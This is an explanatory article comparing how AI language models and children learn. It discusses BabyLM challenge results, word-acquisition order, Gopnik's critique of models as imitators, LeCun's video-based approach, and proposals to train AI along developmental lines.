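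In a study of 34 models, induction heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and those models then became much better at using earlier parts of a text. This may explain why BabyLM models can't learn a new task from a few examples, since even the Strict track stops at a billion words. The child with the board game can do so after a tiny fraction of that many words. Like people, models learn a new fact more efficiently when it relates to something they have already learned.

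The order in which a model acquires skills is weak evidence that it learns like a child, even when that order resembles a child learning to count before she learns to add. A mechanism that uses another's output can't work until the other exists, just as builders can't put up a roof before the walls that support it.

A stricter test is whether models learn particular words in the same order as children. BabyLM entrants have to save copies of their models throughout training. The organisers' software measures how well each copy predicts a given word, uses this to estimate when the model learned the word, and compares the result with the age at which children learn it. A model called MoEP did particularly well on this test in 2025, although its design, which divides work among several specialised parts, has no obvious connection with how children learn.

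The 2026 results are worse. Yang and colleagues average this word-order score with a measure of how well a model predicts people's reading times. Their own model ranks first overall but scores only 4.1 out of 100 on this average. BabySteps, the entry with the best score on language tasks, scored −3.7. The reading measure can't be negative, so BabySteps' word-order score must be, which means it tended slightly to learn earlier the words that children learn later. One likely reason for such differences is that "the" appears constantly in a model's training text, so the model quickly learns where it goes, whereas children usually say "ball" long before "the".

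Some AI models get worse before they get better, as children do, but at a different task. Many English-speaking children first say "went", then "goed", and later "went" again. Charpentier and colleagues found a similar dip in how well some models kept track of objects in boxes. The models made no progress on the past tense of made-up verbs for the first 10 to 50 million words, and then improved.

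Teachers put easy material first, so many BabyLM entrants have tried giving their models short or simple sentences before harder ones. Bazin and colleagues report that this hasn't consistently helped. Choosing material based on what the model finds difficult has worked better, but a parent couldn't choose every sentence a child hears that way.

### Imitation and exploration

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the analogy between AI models and children is fundamentally wrong. In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she compared large models to writing, printing and libraries, technologies that pass on what people already know and can be enormously valuable without being intelligent. Children also learn by imitation, but in her view they explore the world to find out what is true, which models don't do.

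In one experiment by Gopnik and her colleagues, someone has to draw a circle without a compass. The choices include a ruler, which people usually associate with compasses, and a teapot. Only the teapot works, because you can trace around its round base. Young children picked a suitable object more often than the models of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that models were better at repeating familiar associations than at finding a new use for something.

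Babies explore long before they can talk. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes how eight-month-olds in high chairs drop one toy after another and watch each one fall. By about ten months they expect objects to fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. He thinks a machine could be curious in the same way if it could identify its unreliable predictions and then try the actions with the most uncertain results.

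The discoveries of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only transmit what people know, since nobody had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem to pass on. The way GPT-6 Astra worked out the games of ARC-AGI-3 is also close to what Gopnik says children do.

Another example comes from BabyLM itself, where the leading Strict-Small model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University. Yang and colleagues report that the system read the literature, invented training methods, ran experiments and used the findings to design its next model. In one experiment, a model regained its performance on familiar examples but couldn't apply the same method to new ones, so the system designed later training to check for this. The leading model's margin over the best outside entry was small, 42.25 points to 41.80, but the system had found out something about learning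 that wasn't in its instructions.

Part of Gopnik's distinction still holds. A model that trains on the results of its own attempts is no longer only imitating, because a proof checker or a game can show that an idea is wrong even if people have always believed it. The progress since 2023 may therefore support her view that finding the truth takes more than copying text, while showing that developers can add what was missing. Her paper's title allowed for this by referring to what models could not do "(yet)".

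The comparison with children also depends on what counts as a discovery. A baby who works out that toys fall has learned something new to her, from little prior knowledge and without anyone setting the question. The Navier–Stokes solution was new to everyone, but people had chosen the problem and the model had read a great deal of mathematics. AI is now far ahead of children at discovering things that nobody knew. Children probably need much less prior knowledge to make discoveries, and they choose more of their own questions.

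### Proposals to grow AI like a child

Alan Turing's child machine was the first proposal of this kind, and several groups are now pursuing versions of it. Luo and colleagues want future models to acquire core knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects, space and other people, before harder skills. They think models fail unpredictably at difficult tasks because their advanced skills don't rest on simpler ones. To fix this, they would generate huge numbers of artificial examples of the situations babies learn from.

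LeCun's company, AMI, is starting with video. A program that tries to predict every pixel of the next frame will fail, because some details, such as the pattern on a carpet that hasn't come into view, can't be predicted. LeCun's method learns a simplified description of a scene and predicts only that. According to The Next Web, LeCun says AMI's models already detect physically impossible events in videos. Other researchers are organising a competition for models that learn language and vision together. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) describes it as an effort to close the gap in efficiency between models and infants.

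The practical argument for these projects is that developers may run out of good text, and a model that learned as efficiently as a child wouldn't need so much. It might also learn skills that people seldom write down. LeCun's examples on the podcast were a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old who can fill a dishwasher after being shown once.

The best-known objection comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should stop building their own ideas about objects and space into machines, because general methods that use increasing computing power eventually work better. Luo and colleagues reply that larger models hadn't become better at some of the simplest abilities, such as working out what another person can see. That evidence comes from models of GPT-4o's generation, and models have since improved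 a great deal on other visual tests made for children. Luo and colleagues' plan is also closer to Sutton's advice than it sounds, because they would teach core knowledge through large amounts of data, which is how developers already teach models nearly everything else.

Another objection is that childlike experience may not be enough for a model to learn as efficiently as a child. A cat that lives with a family hears much of what the baby hears, but it never learns to talk. If evolution accounts for most of children's efficiency, copying their experience but not their brains will give disappointing results. The BabyLM results point in this direction. Simple speech, pictures, teachers and lessons ordered from easy to hard have brought little benefit, while most of the winning entries changed the model's design or the way it trains.

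LeCun has also underestimated language models. In March 2024, he said that they couldn't really reason and certainly couldn't plan. Models developed from them have since proved famous conjectures, without learning the way a child does. His case is stronger for physical skills, because there are still no household robots that can do what a ten-year-old can.

Small models with childlike training may be most useful for studying children. A researcher could remove every question like "Is the girl who is singing tall?" from a model's training text and see whether the model still learned to form such questions, which nobody could do with a child. If it did, we would know that a learner can work out the rule without seeing an example, though we would still have to study children to find out whether they do it the same way.
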